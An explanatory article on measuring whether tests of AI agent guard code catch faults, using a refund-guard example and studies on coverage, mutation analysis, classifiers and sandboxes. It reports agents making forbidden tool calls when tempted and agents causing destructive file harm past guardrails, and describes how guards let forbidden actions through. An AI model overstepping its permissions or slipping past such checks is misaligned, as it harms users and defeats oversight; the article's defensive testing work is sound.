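# Measuring whether tests of AI agent guard code would catch failures

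## What guard code does and what a test of it can show

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to read files, run shell commands, send messages or move money. Guard code is software outside the model that allows or blocks each action the model proposes, or escalates it to a person or another program for a decision. Some developers call it a safety wrapper. Tests of guard code can pass without showing that it works, because they may never run the relevant line or may run it without checking the result. Software engineers have several ways to measure how well a set of tests would catch faults, and most of them apply to guard code with little change, at least when the guard is an ordinary program.

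### Between the proposal and the action

A model "uses a tool" by producing structured text that contains the tool's name and arguments. A program around the model reads that text and carries out the call. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a study of the tests in ten agent systems, uses the common name for this program, the harness. The guard is the part of the harness that acts after the model proposes a call and before anything runs, so it does not depend on the model's cooperation. In Claude Code, a coding agent, the program, not the model, enforces the permission rules. Anthropic notes that instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but do not change what the program allows.

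Tool permissions are usually the first part of a guard. In the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, a tool call goes through up to six steps: hooks (the developer's own scripts, which can deny the call), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and finally a callback function the developer writes to decide any remaining calls. A deny rule applies even if a hook has approved the call. But if one of the middle steps approves a call, the callback never runs for it. A developer can therefore write a careful check in the callback, test it by calling the function directly, and deploy an agent whose tool calls never reach it.

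Argument checks look at the values inside a call, such as the size of a payment. Limits on file paths and network addresses are argument checks too, though developers often have the operating system enforce them as well. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can write only in its working folder and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A user who turns on network access can limit it by domain. A rule for `*.example.com` covers api.example.com but not example.com itself. If an address lookup fails or times out, Codex blocks the request, which engineers call failing closed.

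An approval prompt leaves the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts. The company also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session; 143 (13.6%) refused it. Its classifier, a second language model that reads a proposed action and allows or blocks it, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The gap is very large, even allowing for two limits on the comparison. Anthropic published it to explain why it was replacing prompts with the classifier, and the testers may have been less careful than usual because they worked in an environment built for the study and not on their own code.

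OpenAI uses a similar classifier at the edge of the sandbox, the confined environment in which Codex works. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewing model approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect systems of this class to provide deterministic guarantees. A rule written in code gives the same answer to the same call every time, but a classifier may not, so one correct answer is only a single sample for estimating how often the classifier is right.

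*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposed permission systems. Twelve of them enforce their policies deterministically, either in ordinary code or by asking the user. None of the 21 came with a proof that its enforcement code is correct. Michael and Roesner think such proofs are worth the effort because enforcement code is a fairly small part of any agent. Until someone writes them, confidence in a guard has to rest largely on its tests.

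### The refund guard

Consider a shop whose support agent can pay refunds. The shop's written policy has three rules. The agent may use only the tools on a list, it may refund only the customer whose session it is handling, and its refunds in one session may not exceed 100 in total. A programmer turns the policy into a short Python function:

```python
ALLOWED_TOOLS = {"refund"}
LIMIT = 100

def guard(tool, amount, customer, session_customer):
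    if tool not in ALLOWED_TOOLS:
        return "deny"
    if amount > LIMIT:
        return "deny"
    if customer != session_customer:
        return "deny"
    return "allow"
```

The guard denies any tool that is not on the list, any single refund above 100, and any refund for someone other than the customer in the session. It allows everything else. Each `return "deny"` is a refusal, where the guard rejects one class of action.

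The first and third checks match the policy. The second does not, because it limits each refund separately, while the policy limits their total. Two refunds of 60 to the right customer both pass, and the shop pays out 120. The function cannot enforce the policy's limit as written, because its inputs don't include the amount the agent has already refunded.

A fault is a mistake in the code, whether or not it has caused harm. This one is an omission fault, a check that the policy requires but nobody wrote. A failure is the observable wrong behaviour when a fault takes effect, here the payment of the second 60. The guard could run for a year without failing if no customer asked for two refunds.

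Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, use "failure" to mean an incorrect output caused by a flaw in the program. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, also count cases where the program follows its specification but the specification is inadequate. This difference matters for guards. If the shop had carelessly written "each refund" in its policy, the code above would follow the policy and the shop would still lose money, and a tester who worked only from the policy would have no reason to object.

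A guard can make two kinds of error. The second refund of 60 is a false allow, because the guard permits an action that the policy forbids. If the programmer had typed `>=` instead of `>`, the guard would make a false block by refusing a refund of exactly 100, which the policy permits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both errors for an early version of the classifier, as false-negative and false-positive rates. The classifier's quick first stage let through 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders the actions the first flagged, cut the false-block rate to 0.4% but raised the false-allow rate to 17%.

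Such rates describe a guard at one moment and don't measure how good its tests are. A guard may currently produce no false allows even though its tests would still pass if someone deleted one of its checks.

Every test needs something to judge the answer it gets. William Howden, in a 1981 survey that the software-testing site DevelopSense quotes, used the term test oracle for an external mechanism that checks output for correctness; a table, a value worked out by hand or an informal description of requirements can serve as one. In automated tests the oracle is usually an assertion, a statement that makes the test fail if a condition is false. The refund guard has four tests:

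```python
def test_1():
    assert guard("refund", 50, "ana", "ana") == "allow"

def test_2():
    assert guard("store_credit", 50, "ana", "ana") == "deny"

def test_3():
    assert guard("refund", 500, "ben", "ana") == "deny"

def test_4():
    guard("refund", 20, "ben", "ana")
```

The customer in the session is Ana in all four tests. Test 1 proposes a refund of 50 to Ana and asserts that the guard allows it. Test 2 uses a tool that is not on the list, also for Ana, and asserts a denial. Test 3 proposes a refund of 500 to another customer, Ben, and asserts a denial. Test 4 proposes a refund of 20 to Ben but has no assertion, so it passes whatever the guard returns, unless the function crashes. A vacuous pass is a success reported without examining anything.

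### Four conditions for revealing a fault

Suppose a developer changes the second check to `if amount > 1000` to try out large refunds, then forgets to change it back. A test can reveal this fault only if four things happen.

1. The test runs the faulty code. Any call that uses the refund tool does so.
2. The state of the program goes wrong. With a refund of 50 the old and the new comparison are both false, and nothing has changed. Only amounts above 100 and up to 1,000 give a different result.
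3. The error reaches an output. A refund of 300 to Ben slips past the broken limit, but the next check stops it, and the guard answers "deny" exactly as it did before. A refund of 300 to Ana comes back as "allow".
4. An assertion checks that output. A test that proposes the 300 for Ana and ignores the answer still passes.

Testing researchers call these steps reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. Voas and Miller gave the first three as the necessary and sufficient conditions for a program to fail, and traced the idea to earlier work. Li and Offutt (2017) added the fourth in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing*, because a program can fail partway through a test without the test failing.

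One can also estimate how often each of the first three conditions holds. *PIE* (Voas, 1992) proposes a method for this, named after propagation, infection and execution. The tester first runs the program on random inputs and counts how often a given location executes. Next, the tester makes a small change to the code at that location and counts how often the program's data differ afterwards; in Voas and Miller's example, 345 differences in 1,000 executions give an estimate of 0.345. Finally, just after the location executes, the tester overwrites a variable with a random value and counts how often the output changes.

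The same reasoning applies to the forgotten 1000. Take some invented traffic in which 90% of calls use the refund tool, 5% of amounts lie above 100 and at or below 1,000, and 98% of calls name the right customer. If these are independent, a random call produces a wrong answer with probability

0.90 × 0.05 × 0.98 ≈ 0.044.

If a test asserts on every answer, its chance of catching at least one wrong answer in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − 0.044)ⁿ, which passes 95% at 67 calls. If it asserts on a random half of the calls, it needs 135 calls to pass 95%. A test with no assertions can't catch a wrong answer, however many calls it makes.

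Guards do badly on the third condition because they have many possible inputs and very few possible outputs. Voas and Miller reported experiments suggesting that faults more often stay hidden when a piece of code has more possible inputs than outputs. The refund guard accepts any combination of tool, amount and customers but has only two possible answers, so a call that breaks two rules gets the same reply as a call that breaks one. They proposed having the code return more of its internal state, even though this goes against the usual advice to keep internals hidden. A guard could return or log the reason for each refusal, so that a test can tell a denial for the amount from a denial for the customer.

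The fourth condition fails surprisingly often. Du, Palepu and Jones (2024), in *Ripples of a Mutation*, planted 43,577 small faults, one at a time, in ten open-source Java projects and followed more than 1.1 million test runs that reached them. In their example of a subscription account, the planted fault marks a paying member as inactive. The test checks the return value and the wallet balance but not the membership status, so it passes.

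In commons-cli, one of the ten projects that Du and colleagues studied, 73.8% of the runs that executed a planted fault had a wrong state when the faulty method ended. At the end of the test 68.2% had one, including a few that went wrong only when the fault executed again, and in 58.5% the test failed. About one in seven of the runs that ended in a wrong state therefore passed. Across nine of the projects, between 60.3% and 95.2% of the runs with an error at the end of the test led to a failed test. In the tenth, the command-line library jline-reader, only about 29% did (74.8% of its runs ended with an error and 22.0% with a failed test). The study compared all the memory that a test could access, so some of the errors it counted may not matter to any user. None of the projects is a guard, and a guard outputs a single word, so fewer errors would survive to the end of its tests. Still, the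 result is a good reason not to assume that a test checks every line it executes.

Three techniques address these conditions, each in its own way.

Coverage is the share of lines, branches or other code elements that the tests execute. A branch is one outcome of a decision, so each `if` in the refund guard has two branches.

A property-based test states a rule that should hold for a class of inputs, such as that the guard never allows a refund to a customer outside the session. A program called a generator produces many inputs of that class, and the test fails if the guard breaks the rule on any of them.

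Mutation analysis makes copies of the code, called mutants, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. A mutant is killed if at least one test fails on it; otherwise it survives. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed, excluding equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they behave exactly like the original.

(Xiong and colleagues divide by all the mutants generated, which is easier to compute and gives a lower score wherever equivalent mutants exist.)

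| | Faulty code runs | State goes wrong | Error reaches an output | An assertion checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Measures this | No | No | No |
| Property-based testing | More likely with varied inputs | More likely with varied inputs | More likely with varied inputs | Yes, as far as the stated rule goes |
| Mutation analysis | Yes, for the planted faults | Yes, for the planted faults | Yes, for the planted faults | Yes, for the planted faults |

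Mutation analysis is the only one of the three that measures all four conditions, because a mutant is killed only when all of them are met. If a mutant survives, at least one condition was not met, and the developer has to find out which because the score doesn't show it. Property-based testing is a way of writing tests, so it gives no score for the tests a project already has.

The four conditions don't fit the omission fault in the refund guard well, because there is no faulty line for a test to run. Full coverage of the function would include only the three checks that exist. Mutants have the same limit, because a tool makes them by altering existing code. A property-based test could expose the fault, but only if its author took the rule about totals from the written policy and had the generator propose several refunds in one session.

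## Listing the refusals and faults the tests must catch

The Google Testing Blog's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives an example of an omission fault that coverage misses. A function returns one of three values: fatal error, recoverable error or success. The code that calls it handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for a fatal error and one for success, reach 100% coverage. A third test, for the recoverable error, exposes the bug without increasing coverage.

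To think of that third test, a programmer has to look at what the function may return and ignore how the calling code handles it. For a guard, the equivalent is to list every class of action the written policy forbids and write the tests from that list. If the guard lacks a check, the test for it fails. The list can also reveal rules that exist only in the code. *Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) notes that when tests written from requirements leave some code unexecuted, one possible reason is that someone forgot a case in the requirements.

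Missing checks are common in ordinary software. Missing authorization, where a program never checks whether a caller is allowed to do what the caller requests, ranked fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from ninth a year earlier. The list ranks the weaknesses behind 39,080 recorded vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses of 2025 Revealed* (2025).

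A policy can have gaps. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) separates omissions in code from omissions in design and in requirements, and a list copied from the policy inherits any omission in the requirements. Research on agents has mostly not addressed this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does nothing about mistakes in the policy. Whoever compiles the list should therefore note cases the policy doesn't cover. For example, the shop's policy doesn't mention negative refund amounts.

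### One row for each forbidden action

A policy sentence often contains several rules, so the first step is to split it. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents follow the written rules of software projects, splits policies this way and gives each rule a row. The row contains the quoted policy sentence, a restatement as a single requirement and any condition that triggers the rule. A language model then wrote a check for each of the 823 mandatory rules in scope, using only that rule's row. It wrote no checks for the 166 rules labelled "should".

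A tester who works from the row alone also avoids copying the programmer's mistake. One who reads `amount > LIMIT` in the refund guard will probably try a single large refund, see a denial and consider the limit tested.

The list for the refund guard has four rows. Two of them cover the policy's limit on the total, because a single refund or several together can exceed it.

| The policy forbids | Refusal in the guard | Test that proves it fires | On bad input the guard should |
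|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that is not on the list | `tool not in ALLOWED_TOOLS` | Test 2 | Deny an unknown or missing tool name |
| A refund to anyone but the customer in the session | `customer != session_customer` | None | Deny if either name is missing |
| A single refund above 100 | `amount > LIMIT` | None | Deny if the amount is missing, negative or not a number |
| A refund that takes the session's total above 100 | None | None | Deny if the record of earlier refunds is unavailable |

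The row for the session total has no refusal, which is the omission fault. Someone who doesn't know the code can find this fault by trying to fill in the second column.

A test proves that a refusal fires if the test would fail without that refusal. Test 2 does this because its call breaks only the rule about tools. Test 3 proposes 500 to the wrong customer, which breaks two rules, so if someone deleted either check, the other would still deny the call. Test 4 asserts nothing. The remedy is to start from a call the guard allows and change one thing. In Test 1, the guard allows 50 to Ana, so a test of the customer check proposes 50 to Ben, and a test of the limit proposes 101 to Ana.

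In *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, Xu and Tao (2026) describe the same masking in eleven checks for software that rebuilds an agent's chat sessions from incoming events. They removed the code that recognises repeated events by their identifiers, and all eleven checks still passed, including the two written for repeated events. In those tests, a separate rule about event order was already rejecting the repeats.

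The missing refusal needs a test as well:

```python
def test_session_total():
    assert guard("refund", 60, "ana", "ana") == "allow"
    assert guard("refund", 60, "ana", "ana") == "deny"
```

It fails today, as it should, and will pass only when the guard remembers the first refund.

### Missing and malformed input

The cases in the last column of the table need tests too, and the refund guard handles them badly. If the amount is missing, Python raises an error at the comparison, and what happens next depends on the program that called the guard. If the amount is Python's value for "not a number", the comparison with 100 is false and the guard allows the refund. If nobody has logged in and the call has no customer name, the two missing names are equal, and the guard allows that refund too.

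How a programmer phrases a rule can affect whether a faulty call gets through. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into two types of guard rules. A prohibition blocks a call while some condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until some condition holds. When the relevant fact is missing, the prohibition lets the call through and the precondition stops it. The refund guard's limit is a prohibition. Rewriting it as the precondition "deny unless the amount is above 0 and at most 100" would stop negative amounts and the "not a number" value, but a missing amount would still cause an error.

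Sometimes a precondition needs a second rule to handle missing information. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a guard that checks every destination of an action that sends out data. An action with no destination would pass this check automatically, so another rule denies such an action when its destination field is empty. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine, such as a market order without a price.

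*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) offers a usable pattern for choosing test values. Each of the seven conditions in its example policy gets one to three acceptable values and two to six unacceptable ones, including missing fields, wrong types, look-alike text, a time exactly on the limit and a timestamp from the future. Eight deliberately faulty versions of the guard each failed at least one check. This is limited evidence for the pattern, because several of the planted faults, such as accepting future timestamps, match the chosen values directly.

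### Kinds of fault in real guards

A refusal can be present but check the wrong condition. In a trial on telephone-company rules, Yu and colleagues' system was given a clause telling agents to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. It produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time they are legitimate. When Yu and colleagues replayed recorded conversations in which the agent had completed its task, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Testing only forbidden actions would never reveal this fault, so each row of the list also needs a permitted call close to the boundary, such as a refund of exactly 100.

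Rule precedence matters once a guard has rules that allow as well as rules that deny. All three rules in the refund guard deny, so for well-formed input their order doesn't change the answer. If the shop added a rule that approves refunds for long-standing customers and put it first, those customers' refunds would skip the limit. In Palumbo and colleagues' scheme, a denial overrides any permission, and a default applies if no rule matches. Testing precedence requires a call that one rule permits and another forbids, and a call that no rule matches.

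The session total is one of many rules that depend on earlier events. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) lists others for refunds and payments, including rules about order status and duplicate payments. The shop would still be at risk after adding the missing check, because the check could lose its record of past refunds when the program restarts, or keep separate records for two agents that serve the same customer.

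*LEANGUARD* reports that customer-service agents working without a guard made 33 data-changing calls that the policy would have denied. Thirty broke rules about the current state or the order of events, and three broke a plain prohibition. These counts describe what agents attempt, not which faults guards contain, but they suggest that a test set of single calls would leave out most of the cases that matter.

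A guard can also keep state for too long. Rashidi describes permissions that an agent receives for one subtask and that stay valid after it ends. The guard in *NOMOS* uses up a customer's confirmation at the first attempt, so a retry needs a new one. A test for this fault approves one action, carries it out, and checks that the guard refuses it when the agent proposes it again.

Vacuous passes occur in guards as well as in tests. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, describes one in a release gate, a program that decides whether a new version of software may ship. On one run, the gate had completed neither of its two false-alarm checks and only six of its eight consistency checks, because a database was not ready. It looked for violations only among the checks that had finished, found none and reported a pass. This went on for about two weeks. Jeon changed the gate to compare the number of completed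 checks with the number expected, and added a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release. Jeon's rule for testing any gate is to include an input on which every case fails.

The last kind of fault is a disagreement between the guard and the program that carries out the action. The refund guard might treat an amount as euros while the payment program pays it in the currency of the customer's account. Both programs could pass all their own tests, so a test that catches this fault has to check the sum the payment program would actually send. The problem is harder for guards that approve shell commands, the text instructions an operating system carries out. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counted 171 public advisories about failures in this kind of approval between July 2025 and October 2026, 113 of them for one open-source agent, OpenClaw.

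### What the published studies counted

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of harm and covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a national vulnerability database. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They labelled 100 reports by hand to settle the definitions, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

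Harness failures contributed to 218 of the 290 reports, and failures of the harness's guardrails (tool policies, command filters and sandboxes) contributed to 147. The most common guardrail failures were policies that did not cover shell commands (77 reports) and filters that checked a command's text but not its effect (52). The counts overlap because a report can have several causes. They can't be converted into failure rates because nobody knows how many sessions went well, and unnoticed harm is rarely reported.

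Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, looked at the code itself, on a much smaller scale. A language model reviewed five files that Kwon picked from open-source agent projects, each 100 to 219 lines long. One was a document of instructions, not a program. The review produced 49 findings in four classes: boundaries that don't match the intended rule, errors that look like normal answers, preconditions that the code never enforces, and checks that can never trigger.

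The numbers are uncertain. The listed class counts of 11, 14, 12 and 4 add up to 41, while a repeat of the review in separate sessions gave 45 findings. Kwon also pooled the original findings with those from a review that used a simpler prompt, removed duplicates, and had the remaining 75 or so graded blind. The graders rated none as severe and judged eight to be false.

Even so, one of Kwon's classes affects how people should write refusal tests. A guard that catches every internal error and returns "deny" fails closed, but a test that checks only for "deny" will pass whether the guard refused the request or crashed. Suppose the refund guard worked this way and a tester entered the amount as the text "500" instead of a number. The comparison would crash, the guard would deny the refund, and the test would still pass after someone raised the limit to 1,000. Checking the reason for the denial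 too prevents this.

Yu and colleagues ran automatic checks on rules that a language model had extracted from written policies, and found structural defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. One candidate required customers to log in before the agent could use any tool, including the tools that log customers in. The candidates were drafts from five repeated extractions and included many duplicates, so these proportions are weak evidence of how often finished guards have defects. The defects are still a reason to test generated rules before relying on them.

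Two studies have larger samples of faults, drawn from agent software in general. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) gathered 13,602 faults from 40 systems and analysed 385 by hand. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) examined 409 fixed bugs in five frameworks to classify them, not to estimate how common each type is. Neither focuses on guard code. Testers therefore have a good idea of which kinds of fault to expect but know very little about their proportions, which is a reason to try every kind on every row where it could occur. These kinds can also serve as patterns for mutants.

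### Keeping some past faults back

The people who write the tests usually compile the list too, so their tests may miss the faults it omits. A fairer final check uses real faults they haven't seen. Before the work starts, someone else draws a random sample of past faults from the guard's repair history, or from published repairs to similar guards if that history is short. Kwon evaluated code reviews with a comparable set of eight files with publicly disclosed security defects and seven repaired files as controls.

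For each fault, the keeper prepares a copy of the guard with the repair undone. The tests should fail on this copy and pass on the repaired one. If they fail on both, the failure may have another cause. The keeper must also remove any test that a programmer added along with the repair, since it would catch the fault automatically. Past omission faults are especially useful because undoing their repair removes a check that a programmer once forgot.

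When the tests are finished, the team freezes them, records a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the files) and runs them once against the faults. Xu and Tao followed this procedure with invented faults. After adding a twelfth check to close the gap they had found, they froze the set and asked a reader who had not seen the test inputs to specify ten new faults. The twelve checks caught five. Three of the others never changed the program's state on any test input, and two changed parts of the state that no check covered. Xu and Tao then added five inputs, and with these the checks caught all ten faults. They don't present that as a second measurement, because they designed the inputs after studying the missed faults.

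Small samples limit what the result can show. Suppose the shop's tests catch all ten of the faults held back. Tests that miss a quarter of such faults would still catch ten in a row with probability

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056.

The team would need 29 faults to bring that probability below 5% for tests that miss one fault in ten, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. Few guards have that many repaired faults on record. A team can also use each fault only once, because the test writers have seen it after the run and it then belongs with the ordinary tests.

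## Measuring coverage of guard code

Once a team has listed what the guard must refuse and written tests from that list, it can measure how much of the guard those tests run, using a coverage tool that records which parts of the code execute. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide to the rules for aircraft software, insist on this order because tests written from the code miss whatever the code omits.

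### Lines, branches and conditions

The simplest measure is

line coverage = lines the tests execute ÷ executable lines.

The body of the refund guard function has seven executable lines: three `if` lines and four `return` lines. Test 1 runs all three checks and the final `return "allow"`, and each of the other tests reaches a different `return "deny"`. Line coverage is therefore 7 ÷ 7, or 100%. Test 4 asserts nothing, but without it coverage would fall to 6 ÷ 7, or 86%.

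Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions instead:

branch coverage = branches the tests take ÷ all branches.

The three checks have six branches, and the tests take all six. In this function, full line coverage guarantees full branch coverage, because the tests can't reach all four `return` lines unless every check has gone both ways. A guard that stores its verdict in a variable has no such guarantee:

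```python
verdict = "allow"
if amount > LIMIT:
    verdict = "deny"
return verdict
```

A single refund of 500 executes all four lines but takes only one of the two branches, so no test covers the case where the guard allows a refund. According to *Branch coverage measurement*, a manual page for the widely used Python tool coverage.py, the tool combines lines and branches into one percentage. For this fragment, that would be (4 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or 83%.

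Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is useful when one decision joins several conditions with `and` or `or`:

MC/DC = conditions shown to change their decision's outcome on their own ÷ all conditions.

To show this for a condition, two tests must give it different values, keep the other conditions the same and produce different outcomes.

Each check in the refund guard has only one condition, so full branch coverage is enough. The guard doesn't have to grow much for that to change. Suppose the shop adds a second tool to the list, `add_points`, which credits loyalty points, and the limit of 100 applies only to refunds. The second check becomes:

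```python
    if tool == "refund" and amount > LIMIT:
        return "deny"
```

The four tests still execute every line and take both branches of every check. Test 2 stops at the first check, and the others give the second check these values:

| | `tool == "refund"` | `amount > LIMIT` | Whole decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | True | False | False |
| Test 3 | True | True | True |
| Test 4 | True | False | False |
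| Missing test | False | True | False |

Tests 1 and 3 show that the amount matters. No test shows that the tool matters, because none reaches this check with a listed tool other than `refund` and an amount above 100. The decision therefore scores 1 ÷ 2, or 50%. The missing test would propose a credit of 500 points for Ana and assert that the guard allows it. Without this test, if a programmer forgot to edit the second check, the guard would wrongly block large credits of points and all four existing tests would still pass.

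Python doesn't check the amount if the tool is not `refund`. Hayhurst and colleagues treat the value of a skipped condition as irrelevant, so on their reading a call for 50 points would also complete the set. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes compiler support for this looser form, called masking MC/DC. The stricter form is safer for a guard. The guard allows 50 points with or without the new condition, so only a test above 100 exposes the forgotten edit.

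Tools also differ in what they count as a branch. coverage.py counts jumps from one line to another, so the new check has two branches however many conditions it contains. The Clang compiler counts a true branch and a false branch for every condition, according to LLVM's *Source-based Code Coverage*. An equivalent guard in C would have eight branches, and the four tests would take seven of them, or 87.5%. Branch coverage counted this way is close to MC/DC, and the developers of SQLite, a database library, call the two "very nearly the same thing" in C. A claim of 100% branch coverage therefore means little unless the reader knows which tool produced it. A small Python package called *pymcdc* lists the missing combinations.

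MC/DC is popular with safety engineers because the number of tests it requires grows slowly as conditions are added. A decision with *n* independent conditions generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. For a rule with six conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least 7 tests, compared with 64 for every combination. Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in five airborne systems. About 81% had a single condition, but two had 36 or more. Testing every combination of 36 conditions at 100 tests a second would take nearly 22 years.

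None of these measures requires a test at the boundary of a rule. To check boundaries, SQLite's developers add markers to the code, each of which records whether the tests have made a particular condition true and whether they have made it false. Markers for amounts of 100 and 101 would show that none of the four tests uses either amount.

Coverage tools also let programmers leave code out of the count. In coverage.py, a comment can exclude a block, and if that block was one of only two outcomes of an `if`, the tool no longer counts the `if` as a branch. SQLite's developers exclude defensive conditions that should never occur, but they also run the tests with those conditions turned into assertions. In a guard, the code a programmer would be tempted to exclude is often a refusal for a rare case, such as a missing record of earlier refunds, so coverage can reach 100% even if the tests never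 run that refusal.

### Counting only what an assertion depends on

The aviation guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote treats code as exercised only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement. Ordinary coverage tools can't tell, which is why Test 4 earns full credit. Schuler and Zeller (2011), in *Assessing Oracle Quality with Checked Coverage*, proposed a measure that can:

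checked coverage = statements that influence an asserted result ÷ statements that could be executed.

The tool records a test run and works backwards from each assertion. It keeps every statement that supplied a value the assertion used, and every `if` that determined whether such a statement ran. It repeats this for the statements it keeps until it finds no more.

One can calculate this by hand for the original refund guard. The assertion in Test 1 depends on the final `return "allow"` and on the three checks before it. Tests 2 and 3 add the first and second `return "deny"`, and Test 4 adds nothing. The tests therefore check 6 of the 7 lines, or 86%. The one unchecked line is the refusal to pay the wrong customer, a gap that line and branch coverage did not reveal.

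Test 3 gets its answer from the second check, so the amount limit counts as checked, even though the test would still pass without the limit. Checked coverage traces what produced the answer in one run, so it can't show whether removing a given check would change the answer.

Schuler and Zeller describe a Java library test that runs a parser on a series of inputs and ignores the results. The test reached 83% statement coverage of the parser but 0% checked coverage. Adding an assertion that the result was not empty raised checked coverage to 65%, although that assertion would accept almost any wrong result. Across seven open-source projects, checked coverage averaged 43% and statement coverage 67%. When Schuler and Zeller removed three quarters of the assertions, checked coverage fell by 23% on average and the mutation score by 14%. The mutation score fell less partly because many planted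 faults crash the program, which makes a test fail even if it has no assertions.

Two limitations of the method affect guards. Some guards refuse an action by raising an exception, and tests often check only that the exception was raised. The method then doesn't count the code behind the refusal unless the test also checks something about the exception, such as the reason it gives. The method can also miss a check when the branch it controls doesn't run. In the fragment that stores its verdict, the body of the `if` doesn't run when a refund is permitted, so the check that permitted the refund affects no recorded statement and isn't counted. A guard's low score may therefore reflect how the guard was written rather than a weakness in the tests.

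*State Field Coverage* (2025) criticises methods of this kind because recording and analysing test runs takes a lot of computing. The objection is weaker for a guard of a few hundred lines. *Where Tests Fall Short* uses the term "oracle gaps" for statements that run without influencing an assertion, and compares several ways of finding them.

### Coverage of a permission table

Some guards are mostly a table listing which agent may use which tool. One line of code reads the table, and a single test executes that line whatever the table contains, so coverage of such a guard has to count the table entries that the tests exercise.

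Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, define a measure for systems in which several agents share a set of tools:

restricted-tool coverage = forbidden agent–tool pairs with a recorded attempt or refusal ÷ all forbidden pairs.

The paper's running example is a small airline service with three agents and two tools. One agent routes requests, one answers questions and one books seats. Only one agent may use each tool, which leaves four forbidden pairs of agent and tool, and each pair needs its own probe. A test in which the routing agent happens not to change a seat doesn't count, because the same thing would happen if the restriction didn't exist. The number of forbidden pairs grows quickly as agents and tools are added. The largest of the paper's ten systems has 12 agents and 12 tools, with 12 permitted pairs and 132 forbidden ones.

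Kahani and Bagherzadeh had a language model write requests that might tempt an agent to use a forbidden tool, with up to five attempts per pair. They replaced the tools with stand-ins that recorded and refused any forbidden call. Agents made the targeted call in 23 of 248 cases (9.3%), across six of the ten systems. The experiment was run once, with one small model, GPT-4.1 mini, in every role.

The 225 other cases are some evidence that the agents kept to their roles, but they don't test a guard, because there was no forbidden call for it to refuse. A team can test the guard by submitting each forbidden call to it directly. This takes 248 short tests and avoids having to persuade a model to make the calls. The count still includes only pairs that someone declared forbidden.

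### What ten agent systems test

Xiong and colleagues measured coverage in ten open-source agent systems, each with at least 10,000 GitHub stars and a runnable test suite. They were mainly interested in the part of the harness that handles the model's output. To isolate it, they wrote a program that marks every call to a language model and follows the output through the code. A statement counts as model-dependent if it uses a value derived from that output or runs only because of such a value. The whole body of the refund guard would count, because its tool, amount and customer come from the model's proposal.

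This code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches in an average system. The systems' own tests executed 44.27% of its lines and 41.18% of its branches on average. They killed 33.60% of the mutants that Xiong and colleagues planted in it.

| Model-dependent code in | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RD-Agent | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| GPT Researcher | 10.67% | 11.49% | 4.47% |
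| Aider | 53.87% | 48.93% | 35.10% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| Kimi Code | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

Coverage varies widely around the averages. RD-Agent, which automates data-driven research, leaves almost all of this code untested, while the tests for Kimi Code, a coding agent, execute nearly all of it. Aider and OpenClaw differ by less than three points in line coverage but by 18 in mutation score, so tests that run similar amounts of code can detect very different numbers of planted faults. Xiong and colleagues report that the tests never executed 38.36% of the mutants and that another 25.92% ran but survived. More than two in five of the executed mutants therefore survived, though some of those may have been equivalent mutants.

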